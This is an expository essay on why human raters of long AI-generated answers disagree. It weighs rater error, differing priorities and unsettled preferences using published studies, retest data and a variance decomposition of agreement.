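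That interpretation is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test. If researchers can split an aspect whenever raters disagree about its score, they can explain almost any disagreement as a difference in weights. To test the view fairly, they would need to choose the aspects before looking at the verdicts.

The physics example fits this view better, because one expert cites accuracy and the other cites ease of understanding. But the second expert doesn't mention the difference between the two types of wave in the published comment, and may have missed it or thought it harmless. The first expert's objection is also debatable, because water at the ocean's surface moves in loops rather than simply up and down, and both types of wave add together in the way the answer describes.

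The differences between experts and crowd raters may not reflect different priorities, because the two groups judged different questions and different models. People tend to mention an aspect when the answers differ on it. GPT-3 generated its answers without searching the web, while WebGPT drew on web pages. If GPT-3 made more factual errors, experts would mention factuality more often even if both groups had the same priorities.

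The reasons both groups gave may also partly reflect priorities set by their instructions. The experts' form asked them to compare the answers on points that included factual errors, irrelevant information, and whether each answer addressed every part of the question. It didn't list concision. OpenAI told the WebGPT raters to treat unsupported claims as most important and irrelevant information as least important, except in extreme cases.

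Length also affects the comparison, because longer justifications have room for more aspects. The experts averaged 174 words per justification, while the crowd raters, who could skip the justification altogether, averaged 46. Counting only the decisive aspects reduces this problem but leaves small numbers. If the two groups were equally likely to find completeness decisive, a gap as large as 12 to 6 would still appear about one time in five. The gap in mentions of factuality, 36 to 20, is too large to attribute to chance.

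The study doesn't need a large sample to show that different priorities exist. A few clear cases would be enough, and the disagreement wasn't confined to one unusual field or person. Each of the four fields with several experts had between five and seven split pairs out of 20. However, the study can't reliably estimate how many of those splits came from different priorities. The experts wrote 58 justifications for the 23 split pairs, and Xu and colleagues released all their annotations, so other researchers could check how often the experts contradicted each other about the answers and how often they only stressed different aspects.

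Raters may also choose by instinct and think of a reason afterwards. An expert who chose an answer for its tone might cite accuracy because that sounds more professional.

The best reply is that the justifications describe real features of the answers. Xu and colleagues removed the references to "A" and "B" from the experts' comments and had a language model fill them in. The largest model they tried was right 76% of the time when given the answers in their original order, and 28% of the time when the researchers swapped them. The comments were clearly about these particular texts, but the test can't show that the features they describe caused the choice. To test that, researchers can compare a rater's verdicts with the same rater's scores for individual aspects over many answers. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) later did this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* and found that experts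 weighed aspects differently.

### When inability looks like a priority

Crowd raters may favour concision because they value it more than experts do. They may also favour it because, unlike factuality or completeness, they can judge it without knowing the subject. Xu and colleagues think this is a likely reason why crowd raters mention concision and specific detail so often. The WebGPT raters could check claims against source documents, but this let them verify only part of an answer.

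The weighted-sum model shows how easily one explanation can pass for the other. Imagine an expert and a novice who both give factuality a weight of 0.6 and concision a weight of 0.4. Answer C is accurate but wordy, while Answer D is short and contains a serious error. The novice can't tell which is more accurate and gives both a 7 for factuality:

| | Factuality of C | Factuality of D | Concision of C | Concision of D | Value of C | Value of D |
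| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 9 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Novice | 7 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5.8 | 7.4 |

The expert chooses C and the novice chooses D. The novice cares about factuality as much as the expert does and would switch to C on learning about the error, so their disagreement is due to rater error rather than different priorities. But if the novice can never tell which answer is more accurate, they will choose the more concise one in every comparison of this kind. A researcher who inferred the novice's weights from these verdicts would wrongly conclude that the novice cares only about concision.

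Experts can have the same problem with very long texts. In *SurveyLens* (2026), a test of software that writes literature surveys, experts compared surveys on their outline, content and references. Their verdicts on content matched their verdicts on outline 69% of the time, but their verdicts on references only 56% of the time. The paper suggests that headings and section titles partly influenced how the experts judged content. A survey with a better outline may also have better content, so the overlap alone doesn't prove that the experts relied on the headings.

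Those who see valid priorities in the crowd's choices can fairly reply that experts have limits too, which can bias them in the opposite direction. A physicist may not notice that an explanation would confuse a beginner, and so give too little credit to a simpler one. Many people who ask questions are beginners, and a crowd rater may judge better than an expert whether they would understand the answer.

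The other reply is that lack of expertise is a much less convincing explanation when two experts in the same field disagree. Both physicists presumably knew about transverse and longitudinal waves. But a bachelor's degree doesn't make someone an authority on every question in a subject, and an economist may know little about toll roads. Raters may also fail to think of a fact they know while reading.

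### What makes a difference legitimate

A difference in priorities is legitimate if both raters see the same relevant facts about the answers and each weighs the answers' qualities in a way that suits some real reader.

A researcher can check whether raters disagree because they noticed different facts by showing each rater what the other noticed and asking for the verdict again. If the second physicist learns about the two types of wave and still chooses the ocean comparison because it makes the main idea clear, that is good evidence of a difference in priorities. If the physicist switches, the original choice was probably an error.

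Hwang and colleagues ran a similar test on judgements of relevance rather than overall preferences. They went back to cases where an expert and a language model disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, and showed the expert the model's reasoning. The experts insisted on their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Otherwise they switched or accepted the model's answer as a subjective but reasonable alternative. Experts who had written the questions themselves, on topics they knew intimately, were less likely to switch than experts with a looser connection to the topic. This suggests that experts who know more about a topic make fewer mistakes, although calling a difference subjective is also an easy way to avoid admitting a mistake.

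The condition about readers rules out preferences that serve nobody. A student revising for an exam may want a complete answer, and someone who needs a quick reply may want a concise one, so either weighting can be valid. But no reader benefits when a false claim sounds confident, so a preference for confidence in itself fails the condition, even if many raters share it.

Critics can object that raters often aren't supposed to use their own priorities. The WebGPT raters had to judge how useful an answer would be to the person who asked the question. Under that instruction, a rater who gives concision a high weight is guessing what the asker values, and may be wrong. Most of Xu and colleagues' questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", so a physicist who rejects a clear comparison on a technicality may be using weights that suit a physics student but not the person who asked.

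This objection works when raters know who the reader is, but often they don't. A question about toll roads could come from a child with homework or a driver annoyed by a fee, and many other people may read the same answer later. The researchers may not specify a reader either. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 conference papers in which people evaluated long generated texts, and found that only around half included guidelines for the raters or justified the choice of qualities to rate. Some of the others may have given their raters guidelines without publishing them. But without guidance, two raters can imagine different readers and each judge the answer correctly for the reader they have in mind.

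A rater's weights must also be fairly stable over time. Someone who gives concision a weight of 0.1 one week and 0.4 the next, for no reason, would prefer Answer A in the opening example the first week and Answer B the second. Each verdict would suit some reader, but the change wouldn't reflect a difference in priorities between people, because the same person gave both.

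## The view that many ratings record no settled preference

A rater's weights may shift from week to week because the rater never had a settled view of the two answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is a common problem. They say researchers should ask whether the ratings record preferences at all before asking how to combine preferences.

This challenges both views described so far. People who average votes and people who want to preserve minority priorities both assume that each rater has a preference and that the task captures it. If a rater had no preference, neither averaging votes nor modeling that rater's priorities can recover one.

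The idea comes from decades of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964, Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later researchers, including Slovic, found that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever comes to mind. People also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

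### Four types of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. In each example, one person gave different scores to the same reply.

| Type | What it is | Example | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task demands it | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
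| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the rating with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The score reflects a failure of the rating process, such as confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
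| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be fully formed | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it, and represent differences between raters |

The reply about Kanye West could reasonably seem balanced or evasive, and the rater probably saw it one way the first time and the other way the second time. In the weighted-sum model, this rater's weights depend on what happens to stand out.

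The measurement artifact in the table is a rater error, since anyone who gave 47 to a reply that merely repeats the question would presumably withdraw the score after noticing this. The table also has no example of a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues expect genuine preferences to stay the same over time and under different wordings, but they drew all the examples from inconsistent ratings, including the example of a genuine preference.

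Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can look the same in the scores, so Ghafouri and colleagues tell them apart by the reply's content. They call an inconsistent rating a non-attitude if they can't think of any reasonable preference about the reply, and a constructed preference if the reply has merits and faults that a person could weigh in several ways.

### Repeated ratings of chatbot replies

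For *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. After sending an opening message, each person saw up to four replies from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the numerical score. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies at each turn.

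Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in this data where one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by 15 points or more.

They then kept only the inconsistent pairs in which the message, the reply and the model were identical. This left 44 pairs, with an average difference of 35 points. They classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference.

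Non-attitudes made up 57% of the 44 cases, but that share doesn't apply to ratings in general, because all 44 were included for being inconsistent. The 25 non-attitudes make up less than 4% of the 683 pairs, although Ghafouri and colleagues didn't classify the other 92 inconsistent pairs. In four-fifths of the 683 pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other.

The classification is also an interpretation, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. All 18 cases involving generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 cases involving subjective questions, contested values or creative tasks were. This pattern largely follows from how Ghafouri and colleagues defined a non-attitude, though they see it as evidence that their types are meaningful.

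In some of the 44 cases, the rater may have given both scores on the same occasion. After the first turn, people rated two replies from the same model side by side, and the model could easily produce the same short reply twice. One supposed non-attitude is a response to a thank-you message that mentions tips on investing money, which a rater scored 100 and 50. The same person is unlikely to have received that exact reply in two different conversations. It seems more likely that both copies were on the screen together and that the rater marked one down for adding nothing, which would be an odd way to score but not a change of mind.

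The slider may also make preferences look less stable than they are. Kirk and colleagues warn that a scale like this can add noise to one person's ratings because it takes more thought than a simple choice. A person who gives a reply 87 one day and 54 another might still prefer it to the same alternative both times.

PRISM is a limited guide to long answers because the researchers told the models to reply in 50 words or less. Raters should more often have some basis for choosing between two long answers than between two greetings. But a long answer has more merits and faults to notice, so raters may more often construct a preference on the spot. An economist comparing the two answers about toll roads might be struck by the depth of one answer on Monday and by the breadth of the other on Friday.

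### Ratings of equivalent requests

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, according to their own values. The raters saw the requests but no answers. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of requests with similar meanings and judged three pairs to be equivalent. There were 281 cases where someone had rated both requests in one of these pairs, and in 16.7% of them the two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

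In the most extreme case, one person rated one request 100 and another 0, although both asked how to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous levels by tampering with its boron controls. The first included the phrase "ignoring alarms" and the second "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to constructed preferences, because the rater seems to have responded to the wording rather than the meaning.

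Scores of 100 and 0 for those two requests are hard to defend. But the equivalence of the pairs is itself one researcher's judgement. In another pair, both requests ask how to find weaknesses in an app by taking it apart, but one adds "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps". Under Ghafouri and colleagues' own rules elsewhere in the analysis, a request with an explicit safety purpose should count as less harmful, so a rater could reasonably score these two differently. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 22% of cases for this pair and 24% for the reactor pair, but only 5% for the third pair, two innocuous questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

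Li and colleagues interpret the same ratings as evidence that people with different values disagree in systematic ways. They gave a language model 100 of a person's ratings and had it predict that person's other 50. The predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when the model saw everyone's average ratings instead. If people had rated at random, their own past ratings wouldn't have helped. Part of the improvement may only reflect that some people give higher scores than others, and 20 points is still a large error. The ratings seem to reflect both stable differences between people and a good deal of inconsistency in how each person rates.

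### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides more direct evidence that people can lose track of their preferences. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and explained some of their choices on a separate page. On four of the 20 trials, that page showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these 200 trials, the person didn't object.

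One participant was given two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

People can evidently give reasons for a choice they didn't make, which is a reason to be cautious about the written justifications in Xu and colleagues' study. But the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again between the same two replies, so nobody knows how many would have changed their verdict. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, so others may have noticed and not said so. The replies were also only 50 to 500 characters long, and an expert who has spent 15 minutes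 or more on two long answers would presumably be harder to fool.

### Whether better models of noise solve the problem

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument that ratings can be unreliable is therefore mainly about close comparisons and questions that involve values.

Critics can reply that developers can already handle instability in close comparisons. A rater who would choose A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula can express as a small lead, and random votes don't affect the Dawid-Skene estimate. With enough ratings, non-attitudes should cancel out without anyone identifying them.

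Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this can work for constructed preferences when the variation comes from legitimate considerations. But they object that some variation comes from features a model shouldn't learn, such as surface wording or the order of the answers. This objection is a good one, because if an alarming word sways most raters in the same direction, adding raters won't remove the effect, just as it didn't remove the shared liking for length in the earlier example.

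They also argue that inconsistency shifts ratings more in one direction than the other. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were on average 13 points lower than the other half's. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing these raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, but their appendix gives the number as 17 of the 150, or 11%. The higher figure seems to include another 11 requests whose verdicts change when only the less consistent raters remain.

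However, the measure behind these results is a poor test of instability. It takes all of a person's ratings on one theme, such as harm to children, and compares their spread with the spread in random groups of that person's ratings. It doesn't compare two ratings of the same request. Requests on a theme can range from mild to severe, so someone who carefully distinguishes between them will have a wide spread and may count as inconsistent, while someone who rates them all 90 will count as consistent. The lower average could therefore come from people who were more discriminating rather than less settled.

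Wu's results are a better reason to doubt that instability is harmless. Wu trained reward models on a set of human preferences after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs left the training signal largely intact, but reversing them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Raters are also most likely to waver on close pairs. The test is harsher than real wavering, though, because a rater who guesses reverses the label only about half the time.

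If each rater judges each pair only once, even a good model of noise can't separate firm disagreement from wavering. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5–8% of items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between, and letting them answer "unsure". They leave open whether using these checks to filter or weight ratings would produce better reward models.

### Different readings of the same question

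Repeating the question may not reveal that raters understand a word such as "helpful" differently, because each may apply their own meaning consistently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable.

Suppose someone asks for advice about an elderly parent who keeps falling. One answer lists safety measures for the home, and the other is shorter and more comforting. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, the first will consistently choose the list and the second the comforting answer. Their ratings will look the same as those of two people with different priorities.

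Ghafouri and colleagues think the distinction matters because a developer might personalise the model if people have different values, but should fix the question if they read it differently. One way to find out is to tell both raters that "helpful" means informative here. If the second rater had only understood the word differently, the disagreement should end. A rater with different priorities may follow the instruction but still think the model should send the comforting answer. The two causes will often overlap, since people who value emotional support are probably more likely to read "helpful" as comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to detect different readings, but their own experiments test only consistency.

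### Whose view the rater should apply

Researchers can prevent some of this confusion by deciding whose view they want. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask raters for their own views in order to study the range of opinion. In prescriptive annotation, they ask raters to set their own views aside and apply a single view spelled out in guidelines.

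Röttger and colleagues compared the approaches by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Percentage agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters given the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters asked for their personal opinions. The posts that divided one group also tended to divide the other, which suggests that raters with only a definition fell back on their own views. A researcher who gives raters a one-line definition may therefore believe the raters are applying a standard when they are mostly giving opinions.

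If raters are applying guidelines, disagreement shows that someone misapplied them or that the guidelines are unclear. Disagreement among raters who are giving their own views may be what the researchers wanted to find, though Röttger and colleagues note that it can still result from a mistake.

The question "Which answer is better?" doesn't specify which approach raters should take, so the same disagreement can reflect an error or provide useful information. Coyne argued that this depends on why the company hired the raters. If the company has decided that its model should always put uncertainty first, the expert who preferred the baldness answer with more causes made an error. If the company wants to know what readers prefer, that expert's rating is as informative as the opposite one.

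Developers have often left the purpose of ratings unclear. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point to a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues on training language models from human preferences. That paper describes the evaluation of summaries as "both subjective and multidimensional" and, on the same page, discusses averaging away the "noise" in the labels. By contrast, Bai and colleagues, who created the HH-RLHF dataset, openly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". When Pan and colleagues estimate that 39% of the labels in that dataset are noise, they are therefore holding raters to a common standard that nobody had asked them to follow.

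How much it matters whether raters have settled preferences also depends on the purpose of the ratings. Someone with no opinion about explanations of baldness can still check whether each one admits uncertainty. If their verdict changes a week later, they misapplied the rule at least once, which is ordinary rater error. Ghafouri and colleagues' challenge is much more serious when researchers want the raters' own views, because a verdict with no view behind it is not evidence of what anyone prefers.

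## Whether raters agree with themselves

Researchers can test the three views by showing raters the same two answers again later. If raters disagree because they make careless mistakes or have no settled preference, they should often reverse their own verdicts. If they disagree because they have different priorities, each should repeat their verdict and still disagree with the others.

The even case from the first section shows how far apart the predictions can be. Two raters agreed on 65% of 200 pairs, and three explanations fitted that figure equally well. They don't all predict the same self-agreement, which is how often one rater gives the same verdict twice:

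| Explanation | Agreement between raters | Self-agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each rater slips at random on 23% of pairs | 65% | 65% |
| Raters never slip but have different priorities | 65% | 100% |
| Raters share a real preference on 60 pairs and choose at random on 140 | 65% | 65% |

A retest can therefore separate fixed priorities from the other two explanations. It can't tell a random slip from a random choice.

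### Dividing disagreement into two parts

Real raters probably do a bit of everything, and a retest can show how much of their disagreement is unstable. Take one pair of answers, and let p_r be the chance that rater r prefers A on any one occasion. If the rater's two verdicts are independent, the chance that they match is:

self-agreement of rater r = p_r² + (1 − p_r)² = 1 − 2p_r + 2p_r²

Two different raters, r and s, agree with probability p_r × p_s + (1 − p_r)(1 − p_s). If m is the average of p_r over all raters, two raters picked at random agree with probability:

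agreement between raters = m² + (1 − m)² = 1 − 2m + 2m²

Now average the first formula over all raters and subtract the second. The terms 1 and −2m cancel, which leaves:

average self-agreement − agreement between raters = 2 × (average of p_r² − m²) = 2 × Var(p_r)

Var(p_r), the variance of p_r, measures how much raters differ in their chance of preferring A. It is zero if all raters have the same chance, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half always choose A and half always choose B. For a set of pairs, the formula uses the average variance.

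Suppose raters agree with themselves 75% of the time and with each other 60% of the time. Two raters with the same chance of preferring each answer would disagree as often as each disagrees with themselves, 25% of the time. So of the 40 percentage points of disagreement between raters, 25 come from instability and the other 15 from stable differences between people.

*An Investigation into the Self-Consistency of Raters*, a study of essay marking in a national exam in Pakistan, argues that raters who aren't consistent with themselves can't be expected to agree with each other. The formula supports this. Because a variance can't be negative, agreement between raters can't exceed average self-agreement on the same pairs. But perfectly consistent raters may still disagree about everything.

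The formula also can't detect when all raters share a preference for long answers. That preference raises both kinds of agreement, so the gap between them looks normal.

### What can distort the result

The main assumption is that the second verdict is independent of the first. A rater who remembers choosing A may choose it again to be consistent or to avoid rereading. If raters with a true self-agreement of 75% remember and copy their earlier choice in a fifth of cases, their measured self-agreement will be 80%. The apparent stable difference then grows from 15 points to 20, although nobody's priorities have changed. A longer gap between sessions makes copying less likely, but it also gives raters time to learn something new or change their minds for good reasons, which the formula counts as instability.

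Both agreement figures must also come from the same kind of raters, judging the same pairs on the same scale. The researcher should swap the positions of the two answers on the repeat. Otherwise, a rater who habitually picks the answer on the left will seem to have consistent preferences.

Raters with stable priorities can still change their verdicts when two answers are close. In the earlier example of a weighted sum, a rater who gives concision a weight of 0.25 values Answer B at 7.2 and Answer A at 7.1, so a slight misreading of either answer would reverse the verdict. Low self-agreement on close pairs is therefore weak evidence against different priorities. If raters usually agree with themselves but often disagree with each other, that is strong evidence of some stable difference between them.

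### Retests on long answers

Few researchers have retested people on long answers. The most relevant retest is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it knows about them. Participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but it had facts about the participant for only one. Participants rated which answer they would prefer to receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

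Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices:

| Original preference | Same side on the repeat | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People seem more consistent about strong preferences, as one would expect, though a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

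These raters were judging answers to their own questions, for their own use, so they didn't have to guess what another reader wanted. Overall, they still failed to pick the same side about a third of the time, which is hard to explain if disagreement about long answers is nearly all due to priorities.

But the figure is rough. Some of the 24 mismatches may be repeats judged "about the same" rather than reversals. If the 75 repeats were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 57% to 77%, but only ten people supplied them, so the real uncertainty is greater. The pairs were also atypical, because a language model had picked the 15 out of 100 for each participant in which personal facts made the most substantial difference to the answer.

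We can't find the stable difference by subtracting another study's agreement figure from this 68%, because the two figures describe different people, answers and scales. Xu and colleagues' experts, for example, agreed with each other about 80% of the time, so subtracting their figure would give a difference of −12 points and a negative variance, which is impossible. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has no figure for agreement between raters, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and nobody else judged the same pairs.

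The study also compares its reward model, which predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, with raters' 73.9% self-agreement on them. A model can predict people's choices more often than they repeat them, so the small gap doesn't show that this model is close to the best possible. For example, someone who chooses A nine times out of ten agrees with themselves 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts A will be right 90% of the time.

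Results are similar for an older kind of long answer. *Quality assessment of expert answers to lay questions about cystic fibrosis* had raters grade the content of experts' written answers twice. Depending on the rater, the two grades matched for between 48% and 76% of the answers. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.02 for the least consistent rater, barely above chance.

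The raters' average grade was much steadier and stayed the same for 84% of the answers. Averaging evidently cancels a good deal of instability, as the error view predicts. But the average would also be perfectly steady if each rater had fixed but different priorities, so a steady average doesn't show that the raters shared a standard.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing, on the same material, how well raters agree with themselves and with each other. Eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and each saw three pairs a second time with the order reversed. On overall similarity, they gave the same rating in 16 of the 24 repeats and were within one point in the rest. Two different annotators were within one point of each other 78.1% of the time.

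The formula for two-way choices doesn't apply exactly to this measure, but a gap between 100% and 78.1% points to stable differences between people. Even with only 24 repeats, the true self-agreement within one point is unlikely to be below about 88%. But annotators may have remembered their first scores, since as few as 12 other items separated a repeat from the original. They were also judging similarity, not preference. Some may give higher scores than others, which would matter much less if they had to choose between two answers.

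Raters can't be expected to agree with themselves perfectly, even on short texts. In *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, people labelled the sentiment of single sentences and then labelled 72 of them again a week later. Those with minimal instructions gave the same label 80.2% of the time, and those with detailed instructions 76.8%.

These studies suggest that instability is too large to ignore, and Qiu and colleagues' ratings suggest that the same is true of stable differences. None of them measures both for preferences between long answers, so nobody can yet replace the invented 25 and 15 points with real numbers.

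### When a stable difference counts as noise

Psychologists who study professional judgement make a similar division but draw a different conclusion from it. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, a summary of the book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. They describe three sources, using the example of judges who sentence criminals:

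- Level noise: one judge is harsher than another on average.
- Occasion noise: the same judge gives different sentences on different days, perhaps because of tiredness or mood.
- Pattern noise: judges rank the cases differently. One may be especially hard on repeat offenders, another on people who harm vulnerable victims.

*Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies the book to cancer treatment, gives the formula total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². The article counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, so removing occasion noise leaves the stable part of pattern noise.

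This breakdown also applies to preferences between two answers. Harshness has little effect, because a rater who marks every answer down by two points will still prefer the same one. That leaves occasion noise, which corresponds to the 25 points of instability in the invented example, and stable pattern noise, which corresponds to the other 15.

The stable part is what the previous sections called a difference in priorities. Sibony and Sunstein agree that it reflects people's values, preferences and tastes, but they still call it noise, because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is available. They add that people usually celebrate this individuality, but that it becomes a liability when consistency is expected.

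*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) shows how large stable pattern noise can be among experts. The researchers analysed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. Experts could also tag a paper as, for example, a new finding or good for teaching. Differences in how much each expert's rating depended on these qualities accounted for 49.5% of the variance in ratings. Differences in overall severity accounted for 11.5%, and differences between the papers and journals for only 7%.

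As a check, Ward and colleagues shuffled the scores for the qualities among the ratings, and the 49.5% fell to 0.6%, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of fitting a flexible model. But the experts chose the tags themselves, so the model can't fully separate experts who value novelty differently from experts who disagree about what is novel. The experts also mostly chose papers they thought worth recommending, so quality varied less than it would in a random sample, and the experts' priorities could affect the ratings more.

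Ward and colleagues call all this noise because they believe research assessment should reflect the quality of the work and not the judges' personal preferences. That standard is reasonable for a system that affects funding and careers. For long answers, the 15 points of stable difference count as noise only if raters are supposed to apply the company's policy instead of their own preferences.

### Removing instability before measuring disagreement

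*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines a rater's primary label as the one the rater would give most often if asked about the same item many times with no memory of earlier answers. It uses retests to estimate how many raters have each primary label.

For a choice between two labels, it works like this:

1. Find raters who labelled the same item twice, and calculate how often they contradicted themselves. Call this rate d. Because few items have many repeats, combine items on which the raters were similarly divided.
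2. Work out f, the chance that a rater departs from their primary label on one occasion. Raters contradict themselves when they depart from it exactly once in two tries, so d = 2f(1 − f). Solving this gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.
3. Correct the observed split. If a share p of the votes is for A, the share of raters whose primary label is A is (p − f) / (1 − 2f).

Gordon and colleagues work through an example in which six of ten people called an online comment toxic. On comments with a similar split, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a probability f of 0.176 that any one answer differs from the person's primary label, the one they would give most often. Correcting for this raises the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" from 60% to (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. About a third of people still have the opposite primary label.

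Applied to the invented figures, the same method gives an f of about 0.146 for 25% self-disagreement. If that rate applies to every rater and pair, two raters' usual verdicts must differ on 30% of pairs, twice the 15 points in the earlier calculation. The figure is higher because instability also reduces some disagreement: two raters whose usual verdicts differ will agree when exactly one of them departs from their usual verdict. They disagree 75% of the time on the 30% of pairs where their usual verdicts differ and 25% of the time on the other 70%, which gives the same 40% overall as before. The 15 points are therefore the extra disagreement that stable differences add, and they understate how often raters hold different views.

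The correction matters more for some tasks than for others. For ratings of adult content on web pages, a system that always gave the most popular rating would match 79.1% of the raw labels and 79.5% of the primary labels, so nearly all the disagreement was stable.

That result relied on actual repeat ratings, which many datasets lack. Gordon and colleagues also offer a substitute that predicts each rater's labels from those of people with similar tastes and counts failed predictions as departures from the primary label. For the adult content ratings, the substitute gave an f of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from the repeats. This may be partly because it can't predict a firm opinion that few others share, and so counts that opinion as wavering. A developer who used it on long answers could easily conclude that raters with unusual priorities were inconsistent.

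The method also has trouble with people who have no settled preference, because they have no primary label to recover. Someone who chooses at random contradicts themselves half the time, which makes f equal to 0.5 and the denominator in the last step zero. Gordon and colleagues accept a milder version of this point, noting that a fact checker who changes a label may have been focusing on a different part of the article and might be content with either label.

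They tested the method on comments that the same person had labelled at least three times, treating each person's most common label for a comment as the primary one. The correction closed only about 27% of the gap between the uncorrected estimate of a majority-vote system's accuracy and its accuracy on the primary labels.

### Mistakes that last

A rater can give the same verdict twice and be wrong both times. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives an example in which two people check the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One, who has medical expertise, marks it true both times, and the other marks it false both times. Judged by a retest, their disagreement would look like a stable difference between raters, even though the second rater is mistaken.

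An expert with a false belief about baldness could likewise choose the same answer every week for a year. So differences in priorities explain at most the stable part of the disagreement among these raters, and some unknown share of that part is lasting error.

### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that can catch some of these lasting mistakes. Four annotators read 500 pairs of short texts and decided whether the first text made the second true, made it false, or did neither. They could choose more than one label but had to give a reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons without names, including their own, and said whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason for it.

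In one example, the first text says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each advertising insert, and the second says that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second text false because the first says "5 or 6 cents, not $5". Another pointed out that the first text gives only the low end of the price. In the second round, two of the other annotators accepted the reason for marking it false, but the annotator who wrote that reason rejected it, so the label counts as an error despite their support.

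Annotators still accepted 1,712 of their own 1,933 reasons (89%). Of the 878 different labels that the 500 items had received, 129 turned out to be errors. Removing the rejected reasons raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows several labels per item. The average item still had 1.5 acceptable labels, so the annotators' differences included both error and legitimate variation.

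Removing the reasons that most of the other annotators rejected raised agreement further, to 0.69. But this figure is less informative, because discarding whatever the others reject will produce agreement even if the discarded views are sound. Weber-Genzel and colleagues sensibly let each annotator decide which of their own labels to withdraw.

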